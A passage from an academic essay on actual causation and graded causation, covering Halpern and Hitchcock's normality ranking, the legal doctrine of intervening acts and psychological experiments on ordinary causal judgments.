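The book departs from the normality requirement in another way. If a gardener normally waters her plants every day, the world in which she doesn't water them is less normal than the actual one, so under the requirement her watering doesn't count as a cause of their survival. The requirement likewise excludes any other typical event whose absence would be atypical. According to Rosenberg and Glymour, Halpern recognises that such results are unintuitive and turns to grading alone. It is less abnormal for a gardener to skip the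 watering than for the sun not to shine, so the watering comes out as the best cause. But without the requirement, grading only ranks the oxygen below the match and no longer excludes it as a cause.

Halpern considers another change because of an example with a light bulb. One person sets a switch to the left or right, a second person copies the setting, and the bulb lights because the switches match. Halpern's intuition is that the second person caused the light and the first did not, but neither of his normality tests favours the second person. He therefore suggests comparing how much normality changes between the actual world and each witness. Rosenberg and Glymour read this as counting interventions, and object that it penalises a witness for holding other variables at their actual values, which is the central idea of the modified definition. They conclude that the normality conditions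 are ad hoc, each undoing some of what an earlier one achieved. This is a strong objection to normality as a general repair for theories of causation, but it has less force where the candidates are root variables and but-for causes, because changing a root variable and letting the consequences follow violates no equations.

### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern had already proposed another way of grading causes in 2004. In their theory, the degree of responsibility of a cause is

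$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Something that is not a cause at all has degree 0. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the idea with an election among eleven voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single vote makes a difference until five others switch and the result is 6–5. Each voter then has a degree of responsibility of $1/(5+1) = 1/6$. If the result was 6–5 to begin with, nothing else has to change, and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

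In survey slides also titled *Actual Causality*, Halpern distinguishes responsibility from blame, which takes account of what a person knew. In his example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, the degree of responsibility each should have expected to bear.

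Degree of responsibility depends on how many changes are needed, while graded causation depends on how normal those changes are. If all patterns of votes are equally normal, graded causation ties the winning voters with one another at 11–0 and again at 6–5, but it provides no number for comparing the two elections. Degree of responsibility can't distinguish between but-for causes, because $N$ is 0 for all of them. The professor and the assistant each have a degree of 1, as do the match and the oxygen. So do Anne and Bob, whether Bob threw his cigarette carelessly or out of malice.

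## The gasoline and the cigarette: how a malicious act outranks an earlier negligent one

Graded causation can distinguish Anne from Bob, but only if the modeller adds variables for their states of mind and a scale for comparing different people's misconduct. Halpern and Hitchcock add both near the end of *Graded Causation and Defaults*.

### Six variables and a scale of guilt

Their model has these variables:

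- $AN$ is 1 if Anne is negligent;
- $AS$ is 1 if Anne spills the gasoline;
- $BC$ is 1 if Bob is careless, which here means that he does not notice the gasoline;
- $BM$ is 1 if Bob is malicious;
- $BT$ is 1 if Bob throws the cigarette;
- $F$ is 1 if there is a fire.

Three equations connect them:

$$AS = AN, \qquad BT = \max(BC,\, BM,\, 1 - AS), \qquad F = \min(AS,\, BT).$$

Anne spills the gasoline exactly when she is negligent, and a fire needs both gasoline and a cigarette. Bob throws his cigarette if he hasn't noticed the gasoline, if he wants a fire, or if there is no gasoline. So an attentive and well-meaning Bob holds on to his cigarette only when there is gasoline on the ground. Halpern and Hitchcock call the assumption about what Bob does when there is no gasoline somewhat arbitrary, since the usual story doesn't specify it, and they say that it makes no difference to their analysis.

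The root variables $AN$, $BC$ and $BM$ each default to 0. With defaults alone, the modeller could not say whether a world with a negligent Anne is more or less normal than one with a malicious Bob. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore borrow a scale from the law, which grades a wrongdoer's *mens rea*, or guilty mind. Someone may have behaved as a reasonable person would, been negligent (they should have known of the risk), been reckless (they knew of it and went ahead), or intended the harm. The worse the state of mind, the less typical it is. In Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering, $BC = 1$ is the most typical of the three departures from the defaults, $AN = 1$ comes next, and $BM = 1$ is the least typical.

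### The two fires

Bob is careless in one version of the story and malicious in the other. The table shows what actually happened in each version and the best witness for each person's contribution.

| World | $AN$ | $AS$ | $BC$ | $BM$ | $BT$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careless Bob:** actual world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Witness for Anne's negligence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Witness for Bob's carelessness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
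| **Malicious Bob:** actual world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Witness for Anne's negligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Witness for Bob's malice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the version where Bob is careless, the actual world departs from the defaults twice, through Anne's negligence and Bob's carelessness. If Anne had not been negligent, Bob would have thrown his cigarette onto dry ground. If Bob had been paying attention, he would have seen the gasoline and kept his cigarette. Each of these worlds has only one departure, so both are more normal than the actual world, and both people's conduct meets the normality requirement. The witness for Anne's negligence still contains Bob's carelessness, which is more typical than the negligence that remains in the witness for his carelessness. Anne's witness is therefore the more normal one, and her negligence is the better cause.

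When Bob is malicious, both witnesses are again more normal than the actual world, so Anne's negligence and Bob's malice both count as causes. But Bob still acts maliciously in the witness for Anne's negligence, whereas the witness for his malice contains only Anne's negligence. Malice is less typical than negligence, so the witness for Bob's malice is more normal, and his malice is now the better cause.

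Bob's witness is the same world in both versions, as the third and sixth rows show, so in absolute terms his malice is no better a cause than his carelessness would have been. Anne's witness has become less normal, although she did exactly the same thing. Halpern and Hitchcock compare this to the pen example, where the assistant's standing as a cause changed with the rules for professors.

The 2005 definition rules out any witness for Anne's negligence in which Bob is not malicious either. Such a witness would be better than the one she has, and would spoil the result. Clause (b) requires the fire to occur when Anne is negligent and any subset of the side variables is set to its altered values. If one of those alterations removes Bob's malice, the fire must still occur when that is the only change. It does not, because Bob is then attentive and the spilled gasoline never ignites. For the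 same reason, the witness for Bob's malice cannot remove Anne's negligence. When there are two but-for causes, the witness for each must leave the other in place, so each cause's rank depends on how bad the other is.

### Demoting Anne and excluding her

Halpern and Hitchcock set out to model the rule that Anne is not a cause at all when Bob is malicious. Halpern repeats the rule in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* and refers to the joint paper for a model that captures it. In that model, however, Anne's negligence meets every condition for being a cause, including the normality requirement, and only ranks second to Bob's act.

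According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several people's acts were each necessary for a harm, courts commonly hold each of them liable for all of it. Anne could therefore have to pay in full even if she were the lesser of two causes. Courts may consider the strength of a causal connection when they divide liability among several causes, which might reduce Anne's share. Under the doctrine of intervening acts, she would owe nothing.

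In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) separates these two uses of normality more clearly than the joint paper does. In an example he takes from Livengood, a Republican wins easily in a district where neither Jack nor Jill votes. Jack, a Republican, stayed at home because his side was going to win anyway, and Jill, a Democrat, because the process disgusted her. In a simple model both abstentions are causes of the victory, because a Democratic vote from either of them would have changed the result if enough other voters had switched. But a Democratic vote would be highly abnormal for Jack and not for Jill. If the modeller uses normality as a requirement, Jill's abstention is a cause and Jack's is not. If the modeller uses it only for grading, both are causes and Jill's is a much better one. Anne's negligence differs from Jack's abstention because removing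 it makes the world more normal, so it easily meets the requirement and only the grading counts against it.

There are at least three ways to turn her demotion into an exclusion, and each has a cost.

The modeller could set a threshold by refusing to count any witness that contains a malicious act. Anne's witness then fails if Bob is malicious, while Bob's passes, and both pass if he is careless, as the legal rule requires. The threshold has to be a specific level of guilt, because an ordering ranks witnesses by normality but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Where to set it is debatable, since courts sometimes let a reckless act break the chain and sometimes don't. A more serious problem arises if Anne pours out the gasoline on purpose and Bob, acting independently, lights it on purpose. Each person's witness then contains the other's malicious act, so neither person counts as a cause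 of the fire, even though both wanted it.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that when people speak of "the" cause they mean the best one. If only the best cause counts, malicious Bob is the only cause of his fire, as he should be. But Anne is then the only cause of the fire careless Bob starts. If Bob ought to have noticed the gasoline, a court would normally hold both of them liable, so the rule wrongly excludes him.

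If the modeller made Anne's negligence the default ($AN = 1$), removing it would make the world less normal, and she would become a background condition, like the oxygen around a match. She would then also be a background condition when Bob is merely careless, yet courts do hold her liable for that fire. A negligent act also falls short, by definition, of what a reasonable person would do, so it is strange to treat it as normal.

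The modeller could try to repair this last proposal by making $AN = 1$ the default only when Bob is malicious. Halpern and Hitchcock allow what is typical for one thing to depend on another. A referee asked them about a dam that holds in abnormally heavy rain and saves a town. If it is typical for dams to hold, the dam's holding cannot be a cause of the town's escape. They answer that under such rain it might not be atypical for the dam to break. But the rain acts on the dam, whereas Bob's malice has no effect on Anne, who spilled the gasoline before he threw anything. Excusing her conduct because of his would be choosing the defaults to produce the verdict. Halpern concedes that a modeller can always do this, since any causal claim can be defeated by ranking the actual world above every witness for it.

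The threshold is the least arbitrary of the three, but it works only when one of the two people is innocent of malice.

### Comparing one person's fault with another's

Halpern and Hitchcock usually avoid saying that one variable's departure from what is typical is worse than another's, but they acknowledge that they make an exception for Anne and Bob. Their result depends on that exception, because without the scale of guilt, Anne's witness is more typical than Bob's in her conduct but less typical in his. The two witnesses are then incomparable, so neither person is the better cause, whether Bob is careless or malicious.

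The example of the professor and the assistant needed no such scale, because only the professor broke a rule. In the fire example, both people did something wrong, so someone has to decide whose wrong is worse.

Using *mens rea* for this is reasonable, since it is an established legal scale and the example is a legal one. But the scale has no level called carelessness, so it is less clear where careless Bob belongs, and Halpern and Hitchcock do not explain why they place his carelessness below Anne's negligence. If Bob had no reason to expect gasoline, he behaved reasonably and their ranking makes sense. This would fit Charles Duerr's own account in the Kentucky case. But if Bob should have noticed the gasoline, he was negligent too, and he and Anne are equally good causes. Anne's first place in the careless version therefore depends on whether Bob should have noticed the gasoline. Bob's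 first place in the malicious version is much more secure, because it requires only that malice be worse than negligence.

### The malice and the throw

So far the comparison has been between two states of mind. A court would be more interested in what Bob did, and the 2005 definition gives his throw a rank as well. To show that $BT = 1$ caused the fire, set $BT$ to 0 and, as a side variable, set $BM$ to 0 too. The result is

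$$(AN=1,\; AS=1,\; BC=0,\; BM=0,\; BT=0,\; F=0),$$

which is the witness for Bob's malice again. It passes clause (b), because a thrown cigarette lights the gasoline whatever the thrower's motives. The throw and the malice therefore tie, and both outrank Anne's negligence.

The modified definition allows side variables to be held only at their actual values, so Bob must stay malicious when the modeller removes his throw. The witness is then a world in which Bob wants a fire, sees the gasoline and does nothing. That world violates the equation for $BT$, so by the usual rule it is less normal than the actual world, and the throw is not a cause. Bob's malice would then be a cause of the fire although his throwing the cigarette was not, which is hard to accept. The modeller could avoid this result by treating it as typical for people not to throw cigarettes at gasoline, regardless of their motives,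 but that makes another exception to the rule about equations, like the one for the backup assassin.

### Who acted last, and who acted freely

In Anne and Bob's story, the malicious act is also the later one, and it is both free and abnormal. To find out which of these features affects the ranking, one has to consider cases where they don't all occur together.

If both people are malicious, the model needs a further variable $AM$ for Anne's malice, with $AS = \max(AN, AM)$, and $AM$ and $BM$ are both 1. Each witness contains one malicious person, so the two causes tie. This seems right, since the encyclopedia lists a common-law maxim that no harm is too remote if intended, which suggests that Anne could not escape liability by blaming Bob.

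With the roles exchanged, Anne pours out the gasoline maliciously and Bob, who ought to have noticed it, carelessly throws his cigarette. The witness for Anne's malice contains only Bob's carelessness, so her malice is the better cause. The negligent person ranks second here for the same reason as in the original case.

Courts do not treat the two cases alike. In the original, a malicious act came between Anne's negligence and the fire, so she escapes liability. With the roles exchanged, nothing came between Bob's negligence and the fire, so he doesn't. A threshold that excludes negligent Anne would exclude negligent Bob as well, and so would the rule of naming only the best cause. No rule that looks only at the ranking can give both verdicts, because the ranking contains no information about who acted later. (The equations contain a trace of it, since $BT$ depends on $AS$. But deleting that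 dependence would leave all four witnesses in the table unchanged.)

Natural events raise the same difficulty. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the legal doctrine as covering "some very improbable event" as well as deliberate acts, although they only work through a deliberate act. Suppose that freak lightning, rather than Bob, ignites Anne's gasoline. Lightning has no mental state, so it can't be ranked on a scale of guilty minds, and the modeller must decide separately how it compares with negligence. If the modeller judges the lightning less typical, it outranks Anne's negligence, as Bob's malice did. This agrees with the rule that a freakishly large natural event can break the chain of causation, and it means that the highest-ranked cause need not be anyone's act.

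But if a man's abnormally thin skull is less typical than a negligent blow to his head, it outranks the blow, just as the lightning outranks the spill. Courts nevertheless hold the person who struck him fully liable, because the condition was there before the blow. The modeller can get this verdict by moving the skull out of the model and into the context, where it cannot be a cause. Halpern suggests something similar for the legal distinction between causes and conditions. The modeller would then be using the order of events to choose the variables, and the normality ordering would still not take that order into account.

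The ordering also doesn't represent whether an act is free. Suppose Anne negligently lets gasoline run into a field, and Bob is a firefighter with authority to burn off spills. He freely lights the gasoline, knowing exactly what he is doing, and the crop is lost. His act is deliberate but permitted, so we can treat burning the spill and leaving it as equally typical. The witness for Anne's negligence then contains nothing atypical, while the witness for Bob's decision contains her negligence, so her negligence ranks as the better cause. Under Hart and Honoré's choice principle, however, Bob's free, deliberate and informed act should relieve her of responsibility. The encyclopedia's conditions support the model's verdict here, because they relieve the earlier person only if the later one is seriously at fault.

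The model does worse if Bob is a small boy who lights the gasoline because he wants to see a fire. He intends the harm, so he sits at the top of the scale, above Anne's negligence. But in court only a responsible agent can break the causal chain, and a very young child is not one, so the chain from Anne to the fire stays intact. A modeller can always move a child's intention down the scale, but must first have decided that responsible choice matters, and must put that decision into the ordering by hand.

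The model handles another of the legal conditions better, that the later person's motive must not come from the defendant. Suppose Anne negligently spills the gasoline and then bribes Bob to light it. Let $AB$ be 1 if she offers the bribe, and let $BM = AB$. Removing the bribe also removes Bob's malice, leaving only the negligent spill. Under the 2005 definition, the bribe and Bob's malice have the same best witness, so they tie for first place. Anne's bribe therefore makes her as good a cause as Bob, although her negligence still comes second. This result follows from the equations without any adjustment to the scale, apart from the assumption that offering such a bribe is as bad as malice.

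In the cases without a bribe, then, the leading cause is whatever the modeller has ranked as least typical. Only experiments can show whether ordinary people respond to the abnormality of Bob's act or to his freedom.

### A footnote about definitions

Halpern and Hitchcock say that their method should work in much the same way with many other definitions of actual cause. In a footnote, they name one likely exception, the treatment of intervening acts, which they say depends on the details of the definition they use, but they don't specify which details. This is puzzling at first, because Anne's negligence and Bob's malice are both but-for causes, and Halpern proved that but-for causes count as causes under the 2001, 2005 and modified definitions.

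The proof settles only whether something is a cause. Its rank depends on its best witness, and different definitions admit different witnesses. The 2001 version of clause (b) tests the altered side variables all together and does not test every selection of them. This gives Anne's negligence a new witness in the malicious version of the story. Set $BM$ to 0, hold $BT$ at its actual value of 1, and take away her negligence:

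$$(AN=0,\; AS=0,\; BC=0,\; BM=0,\; BT=1,\; F=0).$$

If Anne is negligent and the two side variables keep these values, the gasoline burns, so the 2001 clause is satisfied. The 2005 clause fails because it also requires a fire when Bob's malice is removed and his throw is not held fixed.

Nobody is at fault in this new witness, and no world in the model is more normal. There is no gasoline, and Bob harmlessly throws away a cigarette, as his equation requires in that case. The 2001 version also gives Bob's malice a new witness, in which gasoline covers the ground although Anne was not negligent, but that world violates the equation $AS = AN$ and is less normal. Anne's negligence therefore becomes the better cause even when Bob is malicious, which is the opposite of the intended result.

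Without the arbitrary-looking term $1 - AS$, Bob's harmless throw would violate his equation too. Anne's new witness would then be incomparable with the table's witness for Bob's malice, so neither cause would outrank the other.

Halpern and Hitchcock might also have applied their method to what Ned Hall calls the H-account, which has the same effect. As Halpern describes it, the modeller picks a causal path and may change variables off the path as long as everything on it keeps its actual value. The path from Anne's negligence runs through the spill to the fire. Removing Bob's malice while keeping his throw changes nothing on that path, so the blameless world is again a witness for her negligence. The modified definition and Hitchcock's 2001 definition instead hold side variables at their actual values, and they give the witnesses shown in the table for Anne's negligence and Bob's malice.

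This is a plausible reading of the footnote, though Halpern and Hitchcock may have had some other detail of the definition in mind.

Halpern's later proposal to compare sets of contexts instead of single worlds could also undo the ranking. One set contains the contexts in which Anne is not negligent and there is no fire, and the other contains those in which Bob is not malicious and there is no fire. Both include the context where nobody is at fault. If a set is as normal as its most normal member, the two sets tie, and Bob's malice no longer outranks Anne's negligence.

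## Do people single out free acts or abnormal ones?

Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking puts malicious Bob ahead of negligent Anne because malice is less typical than negligence. Hart and Honoré would put him ahead because he freely chose to start a fire. Psychologists have tested both ideas on ordinary people, mostly in separate experiments. Summers, who used this research to revise Hart and Honoré's theory, concludes that abnormality and choice both have good empirical support.

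### Superseding without a free act

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a dealer sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get at it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that because the two women had been negligent, the dealer was not the cause of the injury. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) asked whether ordinary people also see one person as less of a cause because somebody else broke a norm. In four online experiments, participants read a short story and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a particular person or event caused the outcome.

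In the first experiment, sixty people read about Bill and Sue, who end up with a matching pair of bookends. Sue buys the left one from a shop. Bill buys the right one from a friend in one version and steals it from the friend in the other. Sue's average rating was 4.40 when Bill bought his bookend and 3.37 when he stole it, although she did the same thing in both versions. Bill's rose from 4.80 to 5.97. He steals his bookend the day before Sue buys hers, so a wrongful act does not have to come last to have this effect.

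Participants also thought it was worse for the couple to own the pair if Bill had stolen half of it, so they might have lowered Sue's rating to excuse her from a bad outcome. The second experiment, with 120 people, tested this possibility. When Billy and Suzy log on to a central computer at the same moment, it unexpectedly deletes some emails, which contain important customer information in some versions and dangerous viruses in others. Suzy's average rating was 2.13 when Billy was breaking a rule by logging on, compared with 4.12 when he was not. Billy's rule-breaking lowered her rating from 4.27 to 2.90 even when the computer deleted the viruses, a good outcome that gave participants no reason to excuse her.

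The third experiment varied the causal structure. Suzy is supposed to come to the office at nine. Billy is either supposed to come too or has orders to stay away. Both arrive at nine, and a motion detector goes off. If the detector needed two people to set it off, Suzy's rating was 4.11 when Billy followed his orders and 2.46 when he disobeyed. If one person was enough, her rating was 4.62 in the first case and 4.53 in the second, which is not a significant difference. (Kominsky and colleagues report excluding nine of 240 participants and analysing 234, which does not add up.)

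The last experiment involved no wrongdoing. Alex flipped a coin and rolled two dice, and won. When he needed both heads and a high enough roll, people gave the coin much less credit if the roll had to beat 11 than if it only had to beat 2. When either was enough to win, the difficulty of the roll made no difference.

Kominsky and colleagues explain these results by how readily people imagine an abnormal event not happening. If Billy had stayed away as ordered, Suzy's arrival would not have set off the two-person detector. Her arrival was enough only because of his misconduct, so she seems less of a cause. With the one-person detector, her arrival would have been enough whatever Billy did.

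Dice do not choose anything, so one cause can supersede another without a free act. But the experiments do not show that freedom is irrelevant, because Billy acts just as freely when he follows the rules as when he breaks them. They also differ importantly from the legal case, because Sue and Suzy are always innocent, whereas Anne is negligent.

### A numerical measure of causal strength

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turned this explanation into a formula. Suppose that a person wonders whether an event $C$ caused an outcome. Sometimes the person imagines that $C$ did not happen, and checks whether $C$ was necessary for the outcome. At other times the person imagines that $C$ did happen, and checks whether it would have been sufficient even if other things had been different. The strength of $C$ is the average result of these checks:

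$$\text{strength}(C) = P(C=0)\times\text{necessity} + P(C=1)\times\text{sufficiency}.$$

Here $P(C=1)$ is the probability that the person imagines $C$ happening. It is higher for events that are more normal, either statistically or prescriptively.

Now let $A$ be a second event, and suppose that both actually happened. If the outcome needs both, the necessity of $C$ is 1, and its sufficiency is the probability that the person imagines $A$ happening as well. The formula becomes

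$$\text{strength}(C) = 1 - P(C)\,\bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr).$$

If either event is enough, $C$ is not necessary but is fully sufficient, so its strength is simply $P(C)$.

The game with the coin and dice is a convenient example because the true probabilities are known. Heads has probability 1/2, a roll above 2 has probability 35/36, and a roll above 11 has probability 1/36. If people imagine each event as often as it would really occur, the strength of the coin flip when Alex needs heads and a roll above 11 is

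$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{36}\right) \approx 0.51.$$

The table sets the calculated strengths beside the average ratings that Kominsky and colleagues found.

| What Alex needs to win | Calculated strength of the coin flip | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and a roll above 2 | 0.99 | 5.19 |
| Heads and a roll above 11 | 0.51 | 2.88 |
| Heads or a roll above 2 | 0.50 | 4.27 |
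| Heads or a roll above 11 | 0.50 | 4.46 |

The calculation correctly predicts a large drop between the first two rows and no change between the last two. But it also predicts the same rating for the second row as for the last two, and participants rated the second row far lower. The calculation gives the right order if people imagine heads slightly more than half the time. They may well do so, since the coin did land heads, and Icard and colleagues do not claim that people imagine events at their true frequencies. Still, the formula's finer predictions depend on quantities that the experiment did not measure.

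Icard and colleagues designed the formula to fit effects that were already known, so its success with those is weak evidence. The formula also gave a new prediction. When either of two events is enough for the outcome, strength equals $P(C)$, so an abnormal event should be *less* of a cause than a normal one. They tested this with ratings of Billy in the motion detector story and three others, with 426 people in the analysis. When the outcome needed both people, breaking a norm raised Billy's average rating from 3.37 to 5.61. When one person was enough, it lowered his rating from 4.18 to 3.25. A second experiment, with 370 people in the analysis, replaced the broken rules with improbable events. Ratings rose from 4.58 to 5.58 when both events were needed and fell from 4.67 to 3.89 when one was enough.

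These falls are hard to explain if people call someone a cause because they want to blame that person. Billy behaves worse when he disobeys orders, yet people see him as less of a cause. One reason for caution is that in a later study by Justin Sytsma, the effect appeared only when participants were not asked about both possible causes.

### Where the formula and the ranking disagree

For an outcome that needs two events, the formula and Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking agree about which is the stronger cause. The difference between the two strengths is $P(A) - P(C)$, so the less normal event always comes first. Anne and Bob fit this case, because the fire needs her negligence and whichever fault Bob has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people imagine Anne being negligent with probability 0.2, Bob being careless with probability 0.4 and Bob being malicious with probability 0.05. The strengths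 are then:

| Version | Anne's negligence | Bob's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is careless | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Bob is malicious | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The leading cause changes, as it does in the ranking, but Anne's score changes little. However outrageous Bob's conduct, the formula cannot take her below 0.80, because her own negligence is abnormal and people often imagine the story without it. The score of someone whose act was perfectly normal could fall to zero. The formula therefore implies that a culpable person is harder to supersede than an innocent one. This makes it awkward to explain the legal doctrine with the formula, since the defendants whom the doctrine protects have usually done something wrong.

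The two theories disagree when either event alone is enough for the outcome. Under the 2005 definition, the only witness for Billy's arrival at the one-person detector is a world where neither he nor Suzy comes in, and Suzy's arrival has the same witness. (Under the modified definition, the two arrivals are a cause only as a pair.) The ranking therefore ties the two arrivals whether or not Billy has orders to stay away, and no choice of defaults can change this, because causes with the same best witness always tie. The fall in Billy's rating shows that people also consider whether an event was sufficient, which a ranking of witnesses leaves out.

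The normality requirement does even worse. Suzy is supposed to come in at nine, so a world where she doesn't is less normal in that respect. In the two-person case, her witness is a world where she stays away and Billy comes. That world is less normal than the actual one, so the requirement excludes her as a cause whether or not Billy obeys. Participants rated her 4.11 in one version and 2.46 in the other, and the requirement can't account for the difference. Grading without the requirement gets the direction right, because her witness includes Billy's arrival and becomes less normal when he has orders to stay away. The experiment therefore supports Halpern's later preference for grading alone.

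Neither theory accounts for everything that affects people's causal judgments. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* begins with an example in which Mike knocks over a bottle that Jack would have caught if Peter had not stopped him. The spill depends on both Mike's act and Peter's, but most people would say Mike caused it to a greater degree. If the two acts are equally abnormal, both the formula and the ranking give a tie.

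### Intervening acts in reported cases

Knobe and Shapiro (2021), in *Proximate Cause Explained*, argue that judges think about causes the same way everyone else does. On their account, a judge first considers whether each act was wrong or unusual, uses this to decide what caused the harm, and then decides who is liable based on what caused it. Moral judgement enters twice, but the account is not circular, because whether an act was wrong is a different question from whether the person is liable.

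To turn graded judgements into a legal yes or no, Knobe and Shapiro propose that a later event relieves the defendant of liability if it is more abnormal than what the defendant did. In that case, according to the formula, people see the later event as more of a cause, and the defendant as less of one, than if the two had been equally abnormal. With the numbers above, Anne's strength would be 0.84 if Bob's conduct were exactly as abnormal as hers, and it is 0.81 if he is malicious. A drop of 0.03 therefore takes her from full liability to none. Knobe and Shapiro argue that a reasonable person plans for what normally happens, and that it would be unfair to make people take precautions against other people's worst behaviour.

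To test the proposal, they compared it with the cases in *Prosser and Keeton*, a standard treatise on American tort law. They chose this book because its authors hold a rival view, which made it harder to pick favourable examples. Several patterns fit well:

- A doctor's ordinary negligence does not relieve the person who caused the original injury. A nurse's deliberate attack on the patient does.
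- A rescuer's intervention almost never relieves the person who created the danger, even if the rescuer is careless.
- If an injured person who is sane commits suicide, this usually relieves a defendant who was merely negligent. It does not relieve one who committed blackmail, rape or torture.

The last two patterns suggest that freedom is not the whole explanation. A rescuer normally acts deliberately, yet the rescue does not break the causal chain. The suicides are equally voluntary, but the verdict changes with how badly the defendant behaved, which Hart and Honoré's choice principle does not take into account.

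Knobe and Shapiro's account fits other cases only because they decide, once the verdict is known, how abnormal each act was. In 1928 a New York court held a shopkeeper liable for selling an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old, although the boy's mother had hidden it and he found it six months later. In some similar cases, courts have held that the parent's failure relieved the seller of liability. Knobe and Shapiro suggest that the parents in those cases were more at fault than the sellers. This may be true, but without an independent measure of fault, their account could fit almost any pattern of verdicts.

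A case involving lightning is a more serious problem for Knobe and Shapiro's theory. Someone fails to clean the residue out of an oil tank, lightning strikes the tank, and it explodes. The negligent person remains liable. Knobe and Shapiro say that their theory predicts this, because lightning is not morally abnormal. But their theory combines moral and statistical abnormality, and they call a lightning strike "the ultimate unforeseeable event". In the dice experiment, an improbable event superseded the coin even though it was not morally abnormal. By the same reasoning, the lightning should have superseded the negligence.

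Knobe and Shapiro admit two further kinds of exception. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train failed to stop at a young woman's station, and the conductor left her to walk back along the tracks at night. Two men raped her on the way. The railroad was liable, although the crimes were far worse than its negligence, because it had a duty to protect her from exactly that danger. Knobe and Shapiro suggest that a protective duty makes people think about the crime it is meant to prevent, so the crime no longer supersedes the breach, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The other exception is pure coincidence. A railroad worker went to repair a defective coupling between two cars and fell, and the court held that the defect was not the proximate cause. A fall is less abnormal than negligence, so the theory wrongly predicts that the defect was the proximate cause. They explain the verdict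 by policy instead.

Their rule solves a case that the ranking could not, in which a malicious Anne acts before a careless Bob. A court asks only whether the later event relieves the earlier person, so Anne's malice cannot relieve Bob. But this restriction comes from the legal question and not from the psychology, since Bill's theft lowered Sue's rating even though he acted first.

### Voluntary acts, foresight and manipulation

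There is older evidence for the choice principle. Kominsky and colleagues cite a series of studies, beginning in 1981, in which several people contribute to a harm one after another. Participants rated the first person as less of a cause if the second acted voluntarily rather than involuntarily. The researchers proposed that this is because a voluntary act breaks the chain. In one of these studies, *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007) ran four experiments on chains that combined human actions with physical causes and ended in disasters such as forest fires.

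People might single out voluntary acts only because of how those acts are statistically related to the outcome. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, asked whether statistical principles could explain this preference. If they can't, that would not refute Halpern and Hitchcock, because their normality ordering also includes prescriptive norms. An arsonist's match and a bolt of lightning might be equally rare and equally likely to start a forest fire, but only the arsonist does something wrong. To separate freedom from abnormality, an experiment would have to compare voluntary and involuntary acts that are equally common and equally acceptable.

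Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, tested how a person's intention and foresight affect causal ratings. In their first experiment, people rated intentional actions as more causal than unintentional actions or physical events, and later events as more causal than earlier ones. In the second, people also gave higher ratings when the person could easily have foreseen the harm. An ordering based on the *mens rea* scale can accommodate the results for intention and foresight, since it is worse to cause a harm knowingly than by accident, but it cannot accommodate the preference for later events. Ratings of blame rose and fell with ratings of cause, so the experiments do not show whether intention affects causal judgement directly or only by making an act seem worse.

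The characters' knowledge may also matter in the experiments on improbable events. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado write that researchers have often neglected this factor. They later argue that an action's frequency affects causal ratings because participants infer from it what the characters believed. If Suzy knows that Billy never comes in at nine, she has no reason to expect her arrival to set anything off. On this view, a rare event reduces someone's causal role partly by making the outcome harder to foresee, which is close to the Kentucky judges' reason for sparing the railroad.

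Research on manipulation gives the clearest sign that people care about control. Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating Morality*, studied how people judge someone who does wrong because of a situation another person created. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less if the other person had intended the wrong, but only if the wrongdoer did exactly what was intended. Phillips and Shaw attributed this to a belief that the other person was controlling the wrongdoer. Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, found that participants' attributions of responsibility fell most when the manipulator bypassed the manipulated person's mental states.

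Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking cannot reproduce this effect with a simple model. If the wrong follows whenever the manipulator creates the situation, the two acts tie under the 2005 definition, as Anne's bribe and Bob's malice did. They also tie if the first person creates the situation by accident. Making that person's act more or less abnormal does not break the tie, because it changes the rank of both causes equally.

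Halpern and Hitchcock's theory also failed a direct test. *Following the FAD* compares it and two other theories with ordinary people's judgements about several variations on a simple scenario, and none of the three matches those judgements. The paper proposes a repair that draws on the idea that everyday statements about who caused something are partly about who is responsible for it.

### Adding intention or control to the model

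Bob's malice has its own variable, so the model represents one kind of intention, but that variable affects the ranking only through its default value. That is why Anne's negligence outranked the firefighter's free but permitted decision to burn off her spill. To make his decision the leading cause, the modeller would have to rank free choices as less typical than negligence, even though free choices are common. Adding variables for intention would therefore help only where the intention is itself abnormal.

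Control is more promising, because a modeller can put it into the equations. A person in control of an outcome would have brought it about in other circumstances too. Suppose that malicious Bob is determined to have a fire and would have used his own gasoline if Anne had not spilled any. Let $OG$ be 1 if he sets fire to gasoline of his own, and change the six-variable model as follows:

$$OG = \min(BM,\, 1 - AS), \qquad F = \max\bigl(\min(AS, BT),\, OG\bigr).$$

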